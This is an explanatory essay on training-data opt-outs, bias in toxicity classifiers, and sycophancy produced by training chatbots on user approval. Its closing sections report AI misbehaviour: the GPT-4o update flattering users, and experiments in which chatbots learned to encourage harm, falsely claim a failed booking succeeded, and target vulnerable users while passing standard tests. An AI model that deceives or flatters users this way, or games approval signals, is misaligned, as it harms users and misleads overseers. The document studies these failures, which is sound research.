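The models' averages on the standard tests are nearly the same. The second model leads slightly only because of Winogrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, where it scored 57.5 and the model trained on all pages scored 52.2. Without Winogrande, the model trained on all pages would lead by 0.3 points.

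The scores are also low enough to hide some losses. Both models got about 20% on CommonsenseQA, which is what random guessing would get on its five-choice questions, and 32% on MMLU, a broad exam where guessing would get 25%. A model that scores near chance cannot drop much further when sources are removed from its training data. Every model also trained on 100 billion tokens, so the ones with fewer sources still had just as much text. The experiment therefore measures the effect of replacing blocked pages with other pages, which is less serious than running out of text.

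On the *New York Times* questions, the model trained without opted-out pages scored 1.4 percentage points lower, or 14 questions out of 1,000. Fan and colleagues interpret this as a loss of specific knowledge, but chance alone could produce a difference this small, especially since none of the models scored much above the 25% expected from guessing.

### Medicine, tables and altered facts

Fan and colleagues found more noticeable losses in two categories of Pinocchio, a collection of factual questions. Models trained without opted-out sites did worse on structural questions, which cover facts in tables, lists and databases, and on adversarial questions, in which someone has altered a claim to mislead a language model. The researchers suggest that the blocked science and medical sites have many tables, and that news articles help a model reject false claims, but they did not test either explanation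 separately. Removing all 1,158 news publishers did not reduce scores on political claims or on facts that change over time, where news should help most.

The researchers studied individual subjects by further training models that had trained only on permitted pages. In some runs they added blocked pages about news, medicine, or mathematics and science. The medical pages helped most. In the longest runs, with 1.7 trillion tokens in total, they raised the score on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research papers, from 61.4 to 63.0. The score on Pinocchio's health and science questions rose from 44.5 to 46.9. Adding blocked news did not help on questions drawn from Reuters articles, where the score went from 65.1 to 64.6.

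These gains are small and not much larger than the random variation between runs. In the shorter runs of 100 billion tokens, adding medical pages lowered the Reuters score by 1.2 points, though there is no obvious reason medical text should affect it. Those runs also showed no benefit on PubMedQA. The study presents the medical gap as its clearest result for a single subject, but the evidence would be stronger if the researchers had repeated each run several times.

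The result may also be due more to the amount of text than to its medical content. Among the 50 sites with the most removed pages, the medical sites held about 10 billion tokens, the mathematics and science sites 1.4 billion, and the news sites 1 billion, so the medical model received roughly ten times as much blocked text as the news model. The news sites might also have made a difference if they had supplied 10 billion tokens.

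### Why copies protect some facts and not others

Redundancy can explain why one of the two studies finds that missing books matter and the other finds that missing websites hardly do. When several sources contain the same fact, a model can still learn it if one of them is missing.

Suppose that k independent sources contain a fact, and that each opts out with probability p. The chance of losing all of them is

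pᵏ

If 30% of sources opt out, a fact found in only one source has a 30% chance of disappearing from the training data, while a fact found in five has a chance of about 0.24%. Standard tests mostly cover facts found in several sources, such as which planet is closest to the sun. Names in a little-read novel are much closer to the single-source case.

Fan and colleagues found direct evidence of such copies when they searched for sequences of 50 tokens that also appear in *New York Times* articles. In the full collection, 0.354% of documents contained a match. Without the newspaper and the other opted-out sites, 0.267% still did, often because a blog had reposted an article. Medical Xpress, a health news site that blocks crawlers, republishes press releases and agency reports that other sites also carry. The share of documents that matched its articles fell only from 0.702% to 0.637%.

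More training on permitted pages can also make up for the missing ones. A model trained on 1.7 trillion permitted tokens scored 30.2 on the *New York Times* questions, while the model trained on 100 billion tokens from all pages scored 28.9. Adding blocked news near the end of the longer training made no difference.

But the formula underestimates the loss when sources opt out together. If only two newspapers covered a council meeting and the same company owns both, one decision can remove both reports from the training data. The remaining sources may also be incomplete. A review of a novel will usually name the main character but not the neighbour who appears in chapter nine. And a single surviving copy of a fact may not be enough, because a fact usually has to appear many times in the training data for a model to learn it.

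Much of this redundancy also depends on the publishers whose sites are missing, because a blog can repost a newspaper's investigation only if the newspaper has carried it out. Fan and colleagues removed news sites from the data but kept the copies that other sites had made over many years. Their experiment is a reasonable test of what happens if news publishers block crawlers. It would be a poor guide to what happens if they put everything behind a login or go out of business, since other sites would then make fewer new copies.

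### Would larger models lose more?

A model with 1.5 billion parameters is tiny compared with a commercial chatbot, and larger models may well lose more, because they memorise more and so can get more out of a text that appears only once or twice. Jia and Nagaraj detected a benefit from Books3 in Llama 70B but not in Llama 8B. On the *New York Times* questions, Qwen2.5 models scored 24.4 with half a billion parameters and 36.4 with 7 billion. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have been too small to memorise much, and that they could not properly test mathematics and science, which often require reasoning.

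The loss may also be smaller for commercial models, which train on far more text and so have more chances to learn a fact from another source. Fan and colleagues report that the gaps on Pinocchio became less noticeable with longer training. In their check of the *New York Times* questions, DeepSeek-R1 answered 91.7% correctly without seeing the articles and 99.0% with them. It may have trained on the articles, learned the facts from other sources, or guessed well because it had written the questions itself. GPT-4o, which did not write them, still got 89.8%. Neither result shows how these models would do if their developers had respected every opt-out. To find out, a developer would have to train a large model twice, which may cost many millions of dollars.

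Commercial developers also have ways to get closed text that the researchers left out. According to Jia and Nagaraj, Google reportedly pays about $60 million a year for content from the discussion site Reddit, and the academic publisher Wiley received about $23 million for one-time access to older publications. Deals with academic publishers could fill some of the medical gap. A chatbot can also use retrieval, looking up documents when it answers. As The Rio Times reports, OpenAI argues that its tool for reading live web pages either makes fair use of news articles or has an implied licence from sites that did not opt out. But retrieval does not help with pages the tool is not allowed to open or books that are not online.

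### Models trained only on open text

A developer who respects opt-outs still has a lot of copyrighted text whose owners never gave permission. Some groups go further and use only public-domain works and works under an open licence, which lets anyone copy and reuse them.

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, collected 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, computer code, government documents and old books. They used it to train two models with 7 billion parameters, both called Comma, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. The models did about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 of the same size, which were trained on similar amounts of mostly unlicensed text. The Comma models were comparatively good at coding and academic knowledge but weaker on some tests of common sense. This may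 be because open collections have plenty of scientific papers but few ordinary blogs about cooking or football.

Llama 1 and 2 date from 2023, so the Comma models were already two years behind when they appeared. Qwen3-8B, a newer model of similar size, did much better, but it had trained on 36 trillion tokens. Part of its lead must come from the extra text and newer training methods, so the comparison doesn't show how much a developer loses by using only open text. The comparison also suggests that open text may run out sooner, since the Comma model trained on two trillion tokens already had to repeat text.

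*Common Corpus* (Langlais and colleagues, 2025) describes another open collection, with about two trillion tokens in many languages. Much of it comes from digitised books and newspapers whose copyright has expired. In the United States, that mostly means works published by 1930. A model can learn French grammar or the history of railways from these texts, but not the plot of a recent novel. The scans also contain errors where a program misread the print.

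Collecting open text requires checking the licences, since someone can post a newspaper article under an open licence without having the right to grant one. The Common Pile therefore leaves out sources whose licences seemed unreliable. A collection that follows this rule omits some of the reposted articles that kept Fan and colleagues' models from losing facts. But it can include open medical papers and Stack Exchange posts, even if the sites block crawlers, by using archives that the owners or publishers provide. Compared with a web crawl that excludes opted-out sites, it may therefore have a smaller gap in medicine and a larger one in news.

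The largest test of respecting opt-outs so far is Apertus, a family of Swiss models that several of the same researchers helped to build. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano et al., 2025) describes versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The team removed pages from older crawls if the sites had since opted out. On multilingual tests, the larger version rivalled some other models with downloadable parameters, so it is possible to train a useful model of that size without the opted-out pages. But the team did not train a second 70-billion-parameter model with those pages, so the size of the data compliance gap at that scale remains unknown.

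## Offensive-language filters that lack the speaker and the context

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores how offensive a piece of text is. Newspapers and social networks use these classifiers to decide which comments to hide or send to a moderator, and language model developers use them to decide which pages to exclude from training data. Most of these classifiers receive only the words of a single comment, without information about who wrote it, for whom, or in reply to what.

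### How raters' opinions become a score

The best-documented toxicity classifier is Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 and has offered free ever since. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes how Jigsaw built an early classifier of this kind. Human raters read 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's Talk pages, where editors discuss articles, and marked a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave the discussion. Jigsaw then trained a neural network to predict the raters' labels from the text.

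The classifier therefore estimates what these raters would think of a comment, a proxy for its effect on the people in the conversation. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study Perspective and describes further gaps. Jigsaw's public definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but its instructions let raters apply the label for either reason. Jigsaw did not document who the raters were. The system also ignored everything after the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation does not mention.

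Perspective returns a number between 0 and 1, and each website picks the score above which it hides a comment. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, a much larger share than most websites have. Suppose that 0.9 is an accurate probability for such a dataset, so that the odds of a comment with that score being toxic are 9 to 1. In the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues used for testing, only 9.6% were toxic. There the odds would be

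9 × 0.096 / 0.904 ≈ 0.96

which is a probability of about 49%. A moderator who takes 0.9 to mean "90% certain" would be wrong about half of the comments with that score.

### The same words from different speakers

"See you queers on Saturday" is affectionate when a gay woman writes it to her friends before a party, but it is a threat when a stranger posts it under the announcement of a Pride march. A classifier that receives only the sentence must give it the same score in both cases.

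If friends write 80% of the posts with these exact words, the best such a classifier can do is to allow all of them, and it will be wrong about the other 20%. More generally, if q is the share of posts with a given text that are really offensive, the lowest possible error rate for that text is

min(q, 1 − q)

As with the bakery's sales records, more examples of the same kind would not help, but recording the relationship between writer and reader could.

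Most comments are either offensive or harmless almost regardless of who writes them and in what context. "Thanks for fixing the link", for example, is harmless from almost anyone. A classifier that lacks the speaker and the context can therefore still judge most comments correctly. Its unavoidable errors fall mainly on groups whose members use a word with each other that outsiders use against them.

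### Why "I am a gay man" scored as toxic

Early versions of Jigsaw's classifier gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man", which are harmless whoever says or hears them. Dixon and colleagues traced the problem to the training comments, where people had often used "gay" as an insult.

The table shows how often some identity words appeared. The last column is a rough calculation from the other two, assuming that 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set.

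| Word | Share of toxic comments with the word | Share of all comments with the word | Toxic share of comments with the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 12% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

By these figures, about 640 training comments contained "gay", and roughly 370 of them were toxic. The classifier had too few friendly or neutral examples to learn that the word alone does not make a comment toxic. Jigsaw could supply these missing records.

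For each overused word, the researchers added harmless text containing it until the toxic share of examples with that word matched the toxic share of the whole dataset. They did this separately for short and long comments, because toxic comments tend to be short. Harmless comments with these words were rare, so they used 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed were harmless. They checked 1,000 passages and found that 99.5% were.

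They tested the repair on 77,000 artificial sentences, such as "I am a ____ person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ____", with different identity words in the blank. The classifier's false positive rate, the share of harmless sentences it marked as toxic, varied with the identity word. The repair reduced the total variation by 29%, while adding 4,620 random passages increased it slightly. The classifier's AUC on ordinary comments barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959.

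The repair was effective and took little work, but most of the variation remained. It added examples only for the 51 words the researchers had listed, so any word they missed got no extra examples. It also cannot help with "See you queers on Saturday", because adding harmless uses of a word changes the classifier's estimate of how often the word is an insult but gives it no information about who is speaking.

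### African American English

A comment can also get a high toxicity score because of its dialect. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, give examples from African American English, a dialect that many African Americans use. Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%, although speakers of the dialect understand the second sentence as harmless.

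The researchers trained classifiers on two widely used collections of tweets, one of about 25,000 and the other of about 100,000. They estimated the dialect of each tweet from its words, using a model built from 60 million tweets with known locations and census data on race. The table gives the results for tweets that the classifiers were not trained on.

| | African American English | White-aligned English |
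|---|---|---|
| First collection: accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| First collection: other tweets wrongly labelled "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Second collection: accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |
| Second collection: other tweets wrongly labelled "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |

In the first collection, the classifier was more accurate on African American English, even though it wrongly labelled nearly half of the inoffensive tweets in that dialect. Accuracy depends on how common each label is. If raters marked 95 of 100 tweets as offensive, a classifier that marks all 100 as offensive will be 95% accurate but wrong about every inoffensive tweet. A developer who compared only the two accuracy figures would conclude that the classifier favoured African American English.

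The makers of the first collection found their tweets by searching for about 1,000 terms from a database of hate speech. This search finds harmless tweets only if they contain one of those terms, which could make some dialects look more offensive than they are. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) lists this kind of sampling as a possible source of bias in toxicity models, along with the mix of people who use a website and the prejudices of the raters.

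Sap and colleagues ran an experiment to test the raters' role. Paid workers rated 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with five ratings per tweet in each. One group saw only the tweet. The researchers also told a second group the tweet's likely dialect, and asked a third to consider the author's likely race. The answers for tweets in African American English were as follows.

| What the raters learned | "Offensive to anyone": yes | "Offensive to you": yes |
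|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race of the author | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information clearly lowered the ratings for "offensive to anyone". For "offensive to you", only the information about race had a statistically significant effect. About 75% of the raters were white, and some may have given milder answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment had no correct answers to compare the ratings with, so it shows that ratings depend on what raters are told but not which ratings are right. The researchers did not train a new classifier on the milder labels.

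The dialect estimates came from the words of the tweets, which every rater could read, so the notice only drew the raters' attention to something they had overlooked or misunderstood. Developers could therefore correct some of these labels by giving raters better instructions or hiring raters who speak the dialect, without collecting private information about the authors.

### From Perspective to large language models

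These studies describe classifiers from 2017 to 2019. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw has since retrained Perspective without version numbers, so nobody outside Jigsaw can say exactly how it has changed. When other researchers rescored one set of test texts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. Later studies still found that Perspective disproportionately flagged African American English, text about gay and transgender people, and slurs that the targeted group had reclaimed.

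Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after 31 December 2026 and will not help users move to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. At its peak, Perspective processed 500 million requests a day. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can study it after the shutdown.

Many websites are replacing such classifiers with large language models. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a thread on a support forum for discussion software, one user says customers already do this because they can adapt the rules to each community. The website writes its rules in ordinary language and sends them to the model with each comment. In principle, it could also send the surrounding thread and some facts about the commenter.

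In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general language models, including GPT-4o, and four systems built for moderation on how well they recognise reclaimed slurs. The test used 300 social media posts from a dataset introduced in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), 100 for each of three slurs, one against Black people, one against gay people and one against women. At least five members of the targeted community had rated each post, and by majority vote about 59% were reclaimed uses.

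They measured agreement with the community raters by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky guesses. If the model and the raters agree on a share a of the posts, and would agree on a share c by chance, then

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Across all three slurs, the scores ran from −0.10 to 0.30. The models did best on the slur against women and worst on the one against Black people, where only Llama 3 scored above zero, at 0.04. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been right 59% of the time. Only two systems, both from OpenAI, beat that, and only after the researchers added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt.

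The definitions helped some models for the wrong reason. ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, gives each post a probability of breaking the rules. After the researchers told it that reclaimed language was allowed, this probability fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Its score for finding reclaimed uses rose mostly because it gave lower probabilities overall, so it would also miss more real abuse.

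The comparison with the community raters may be unfair to the models. The raters were asked to suppose that the author belonged to the group, which settles much of the question of whether a post is offensive. The models' basic prompt contained only a definition of the task. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from not knowing who the speaker was rather than from poor judgement. WildGuard, which flagged every reclaimed post, was designed to screen requests to chatbots, not social media posts. Most of the tested models date from 2024, and current ones may do better.

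Language models can also disfavour a dialect when they score text for other purposes. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) examined reward models, which score a chatbot's possible answers during training. On average, these models were 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences for texts in African American English than in mainstream white English, and they often gave the African American English texts lower scores.

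Giving a moderation model information about the speaker and the thread might solve part of the problem. Hartmann and colleagues want future classifiers to accept this context, but they warn that it requires more personal data about a post's author and targets. A gay teenager may prefer having a joke wrongly deleted now and then to having a company keep a record of his sexuality. An abuser could also lie about belonging to the targeted group if that made the filter more lenient.

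### Maghrebi Arabic and other languages with few labels

All of these classifiers had plenty of labelled English, but for many other languages developers have few or no rated comments. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, calls languages with scarce training data "low resource" in *Content Moderation in the Global South*, which compares four of its studies.

One of the four is Maghrebi Arabic, a group of North African dialects with about 100 million speakers, according to the Internet Society Foundation's *Content Moderation in the Global South* (2025). Even a language with this many speakers can have little labelled data. The dialects differ considerably from the standard Arabic of news and official documents, and people often mix them with French or write them in Latin letters. A classifier trained on standard Arabic may therefore miss an insult in Moroccan Arabic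 or mistake a harmless word for one.

In *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media*, Elswah (2024) used interviews, focus groups and online surveys to study how companies moderate posts in these dialects. Measuring a classifier's error rate would require a large sample of posts with reliable labels, which these methods don't provide. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *New CDT research report*, which announced the study, says that many social media companies use a global moderation system. Such a system is cheaper than a separate one for each region.

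Having few labels also makes a classifier's error rate hard to estimate, because developers need labels for testing as well as training. Suppose a company tests its classifier on 50 harmless Moroccan posts, and the classifier wrongly flags 5. The error rate in the sample is 10%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 3% to 22%. With 5,000 posts and 500 errors, the range would be about 9% to 11%.

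Toxicity scores can differ greatly between languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Perspective gave an abusive English word a score of 0.97 and the same insult in Hindi a score of 0.10. A website that hid comments scoring above 0.7 would have hidden the English word but not the Hindi one. Errors can also go the other way, and another study found that Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages.

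### Lost speech and deleted evidence

Suppose a website receives a million comments a day, and 1% of them are toxic. If its filter catches 90% of the toxic comments and wrongly removes 2% of the others, it will remove 9,000 toxic comments and 19,800 harmless ones each day. Its accuracy will be 97.9%, which is lower than the 99% accuracy of a filter that removes nothing.

Accuracy also counts every error equally, so deleting a joke between friends counts the same as deleting a warning about a violent neighbour. It doesn't measure how people respond to having their posts deleted. Some stop posting or avoid the words that were flagged, and others leave the site. If most of them speak one dialect, the next training set will contain less of their harmless conversation.

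The harm from a biased score depends on how the website uses it. Dixon and colleagues give the example of a site where moderators read every comment before it appears, starting with the highest scores. Harmless comments containing the word "gay" would appear sooner than others. If the same site automatically deleted high-scoring comments, these harmless comments would never appear.

A platform can lose something valuable even when its filter classifies a post correctly. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), a study of Arabic posts that Facebook censored, recounts how Palestinians facing eviction in 2021 live-streamed confrontations and recorded people's injuries. A filter trained to find violent images would be right to classify such a video as violent, and its accuracy would go up, but a court may lose evidence if the platform deletes the video.

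Courts do use such material. In 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli, based partly on videos of killings that had circulated on social media. It is hard to count how much evidence filters have destroyed, because investigators often do not know about videos that disappeared before they could see them. A platform could avoid much of this loss by hiding violent videos from the public and keeping copies for investigators, although it would have to store the copies securely and decide who may see them.

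Accuracy scores don't measure these effects, so a more accurate classifier would not prevent them. The platform would have to weight some errors more heavily than others, or change what happens after the classifier flags a post.

### Whose pages the C4 word list removed

Developers also use offensive-language filters, along with filters for quality and dangerous knowledge, to choose a chatbot's training text. Unlike a comment filter, which hides a post from readers, a pretraining filter prevents the model from learning anything from it.

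The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words. C4's team used a list originally made to keep obscene words out of a search engine's suggestions, and removed every page that contained even one listed word. One of C4's creators came to regret using the list. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the dataset with and without the filter and compared the two versions.

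The list removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8%, but 21% of the tokens, because the removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the others. A long page is more likely to contain a forbidden word by chance. If a word on the list turns up once in every 10,000 words of ordinary writing, about 4% of 400-word pages will contain one, compared with 39% of 5,000-word pages. Removing every page with even one listed word is therefore especially likely to exclude long reports and whole books.

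Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were mainly sexual. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. Of the identity words they checked, those for sexual orientations were the most likely to be on removed pages. They read a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged that 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

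They also estimated the dialect of each page with the same model that Sap and colleagues had used for tweets.

| Estimated dialect | Pages removed by the list | Share of the final dataset |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |

The list made African American English rarer, but it was not the main reason the dialect was rare. These figures imply that only about 0.11% of the pages were in the dialect before C4's team applied the list. People use the dialect more in conversation than in the patents and news articles that are common in the crawl. The dialect estimates are less certain for long web pages because the model that made them had learned from tweets.

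Dodge and colleagues write that models trained on such data will perform poorly on text from and about the excluded groups. This is plausible, but they measured only what the list removed from the dataset and did not train models with and without those pages to test this.

### What a model gains and loses when toxic text is removed

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) compared filters by training 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of C4 (without the word list) and the Pile, another large public collection. For the toxicity filter, they scored every document with Perspective and removed those above a threshold, using five thresholds from 0.95 down to 0.3. They then tested how often the models produced toxic text and how well the models answered questions from 30 datasets.

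Removing toxic documents from the training data made the models produce less toxic text but perform worse on general tasks. Removing low-quality documents improved their test performance, even though it left less training data, but made them produce more toxic text. A developer who wants a capable model that does not insult people therefore cannot simply apply both filters as strictly as possible.

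One reason may be that toxic documents can be well written. Longpre and colleagues found that documents with high toxicity scores had higher quality scores than those with low toxicity scores. Books were the most toxic kind of text in the Pile and among the best for training. A model may learn a great deal about language and people from a novel with one violent chapter, but a filter that works on whole documents will remove the whole book.

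The measured gain in safety is less certain than the loss, because the researchers used Perspective both to filter the training data and to judge what the models wrote. If Perspective wrongly flags a dialect, the filter removes that dialect from the training data, and the model gets a better safety score if it then never writes in that dialect. Hartmann and colleagues describe the same circularity in other research. They report that Google and DeepMind have filtered pretraining text with Perspective, so the problem extends beyond experiments. Human raters who know the dialects could check how much of the improvement is real.

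There is still a good case for filtering. A language model learns to continue text as people on the web do, sometimes with insults. If a company uses the model to answer customers' questions, a few racist answers may do more harm than a small drop in test scores. C4's list also removed a great deal of pornography, and a model that learned the word "lesbian" mostly from pornography would serve lesbians badly too. Going without filters doesn't protect everyone's speech either, because abuse drives people out of discussions, often the same people whose posts the filters wrongly remove.

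The evidence is mainly against crude filters. Longpre and colleagues write that Perspective, despite its errors, is far more accurate than word lists, and they recommend filters designed for a particular use. They also found that removing the least toxic documents, the reverse of a toxicity filter, helped with some tasks. A developer building a model to detect abuse may need to keep abusive text so the model can learn to recognize it. For a children's homework helper, a developer can remove more of that text and accept a model that scores slightly lower on tests.

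## A chatbot trained on its users' approval

After pretraining, a language model can continue almost any text, but it may answer a question with more questions or with abuse. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on people's ratings of its answers. A rating records whether someone liked an answer when they read it, but seldom what happened after they followed it. A chatbot trained to get good ratings can therefore learn sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or praising them whether or not they are right.

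### How ratings become a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ChatGPT is trained. Developers first train the pretrained model on examples of good answers, written by people or by existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines signals such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

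People cannot read every answer that a model produces during training. Developers therefore often train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict which answers people would choose. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a number, r, and its developers adjust it until the numbers fit the raters' choices. In the usual version,

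probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If A has a reward of 2 and B has a reward of 1, the model predicts that 73% of raters will choose A. Reinforcement learning then changes the assistant so that its answers get higher rewards. The reward is a proxy for what raters like, which is a proxy for what helps people, much as spending was a proxy for health need in the hospital program.

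Chatbot users also rate answers themselves by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These clicks cost developers nothing, while paid raters are expensive, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Developers also have a commercial reason to train on the clicks, because people use a product more when they are satisfied with it.

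Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he feels well and wants to stop taking his blood-pressure tablets. One answer praises him for listening to his body. Another warns him that high blood pressure usually causes no symptoms and advises him to ask his doctor first. He may give the first answer a thumbs-up within seconds. If he stops taking the tablets and has a stroke two years later, the hospital will record it, but the chatbot's developer will probably never find out and so won't count the stroke against the answer.

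### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The longer account of 2 May describes several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither account reports an experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

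The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and the results of its behaviour tests were generally good. The company also ran an A/B test, which gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new model seemed to like it. The safety tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users. No test required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time.

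Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had to weigh their impressions against the good test results, and released the update because users had liked it. But the A/B test was a poor check on training with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because it measured much the same things: those ratings, preferences between answers, and how much people used the chatbot. If the model had learned to please people at their expense, it would still have done well on the A/B test.

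By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then started adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

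Flattery this obvious was fairly easy to notice once millions of people were using the model. A chatbot that flattered more subtly, or flattered only some users, might have stayed in use much longer.

### What a score does to the things it leaves out

A small calculation shows how a higher score can make an assistant worse. Suppose developers divide ten units of effort between agreeableness, a, and accuracy, b. The assistant's true value to its users is √a + √b, so the two qualities matter equally, and each additional unit of effort on either adds less value than the last. The developers' score includes only √a.

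| Agreeableness (a) | Accuracy (b) | Counted score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Moving from (5, 5) to (10, 0) raises the counted score by 41% and lowers the true value by 29%. Developers who looked only at the score would think the assistant had improved at every step.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this result. It describes the world by a set of attributes that people care about. True value rises with every attribute, but resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all rise forever. A system maximises a score that rises with some of the attributes and leaves out at least one.

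If such a system settles on a final state, every ignored attribute will be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the system could still raise its score by lowering an ignored attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise a counted one, so it would not have settled. This is why accuracy ends at zero in the example.

That result does not establish how bad the final state is. In the example, the loss stops at 29% because accuracy cannot fall below zero, but the paper's main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. One is that an ignored attribute can fall far enough. The other is that, for any value u, the possible states worth at least u form a compact set. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction always leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u. Under these conditions, pushing the score towards its maximum eventually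 drives the true value down to any given level, however low.

An answer can be worse than useless if it convinces someone of a falsehood, so suppose accuracy can fall below zero and each unit below zero subtracts one from the true value. When agreeableness is a = 100 and accuracy is b = −90, the counted score is 10 and the true value is −80. Raising a and lowering b further reduces the true value without limit. But if the true value were simply a + b, it would be 10 at both (5, 5) and (100, −90), because each unit of agreeableness gained would make up for a unit of accuracy lost. The set would not be compact, and the unlimited loss would not follow. The theorem therefore depends on each additional unit of the same thing being worth less to people, which is plausible for compliments.

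The theorem describes what happens in the long run if the score never changes. In practice, developers stop training at some point, combine several signals and withdraw bad updates, as OpenAI did within days. A chatbot can also be both agreeable and accurate, for example when it corrects someone politely. The theorem gives a reason to expect trouble from heavy training on approval, but it cannot predict how soon the trouble will start or how serious it will be.

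### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested how soon it starts. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and had other language models play its users. In each round, the chatbot talked to the simulated users, who gave it a thumbs up or down, and training made the approved answers more likely. In one setting, users discussed problems such as drug use with a chatbot therapist. In others, they asked for help with a booking, advice on a risky choice, or its opinion on politics. The settings used about 128,000 different opening situations.

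Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence if the user wanted to hear that. The booking chatbot's tool returned an error that the user could not see. Admitting the error tended to get a thumbs-down, so the chatbot learned to claim it had made the booking. The researchers found similar changes in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

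These simulated users all rewarded bad answers, which is unrealistic, particularly in the therapy setting. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users approving of harmful encouragement. Background information about each user gave the chatbot some clues to which users these were, such as signs of being gullible or dependent. The chatbot learned to encourage these users' harmful habits while giving everyone else proper advice, even when the descriptions did not call the users gullible.

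Such a chatbot is hard to detect. A tester who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would find about two with vulnerable users. On public tests of sycophancy and toxic language, the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than the original model. Even models trained entirely on users who rewarded harm often scored about the same as they had before that training.

The experiment shows what this kind of training does if some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users do. The researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users behave this way, and they call one of their settings unrealistic. They argue that the exact share of such users matters little, because 2% was enough to produce the effect.

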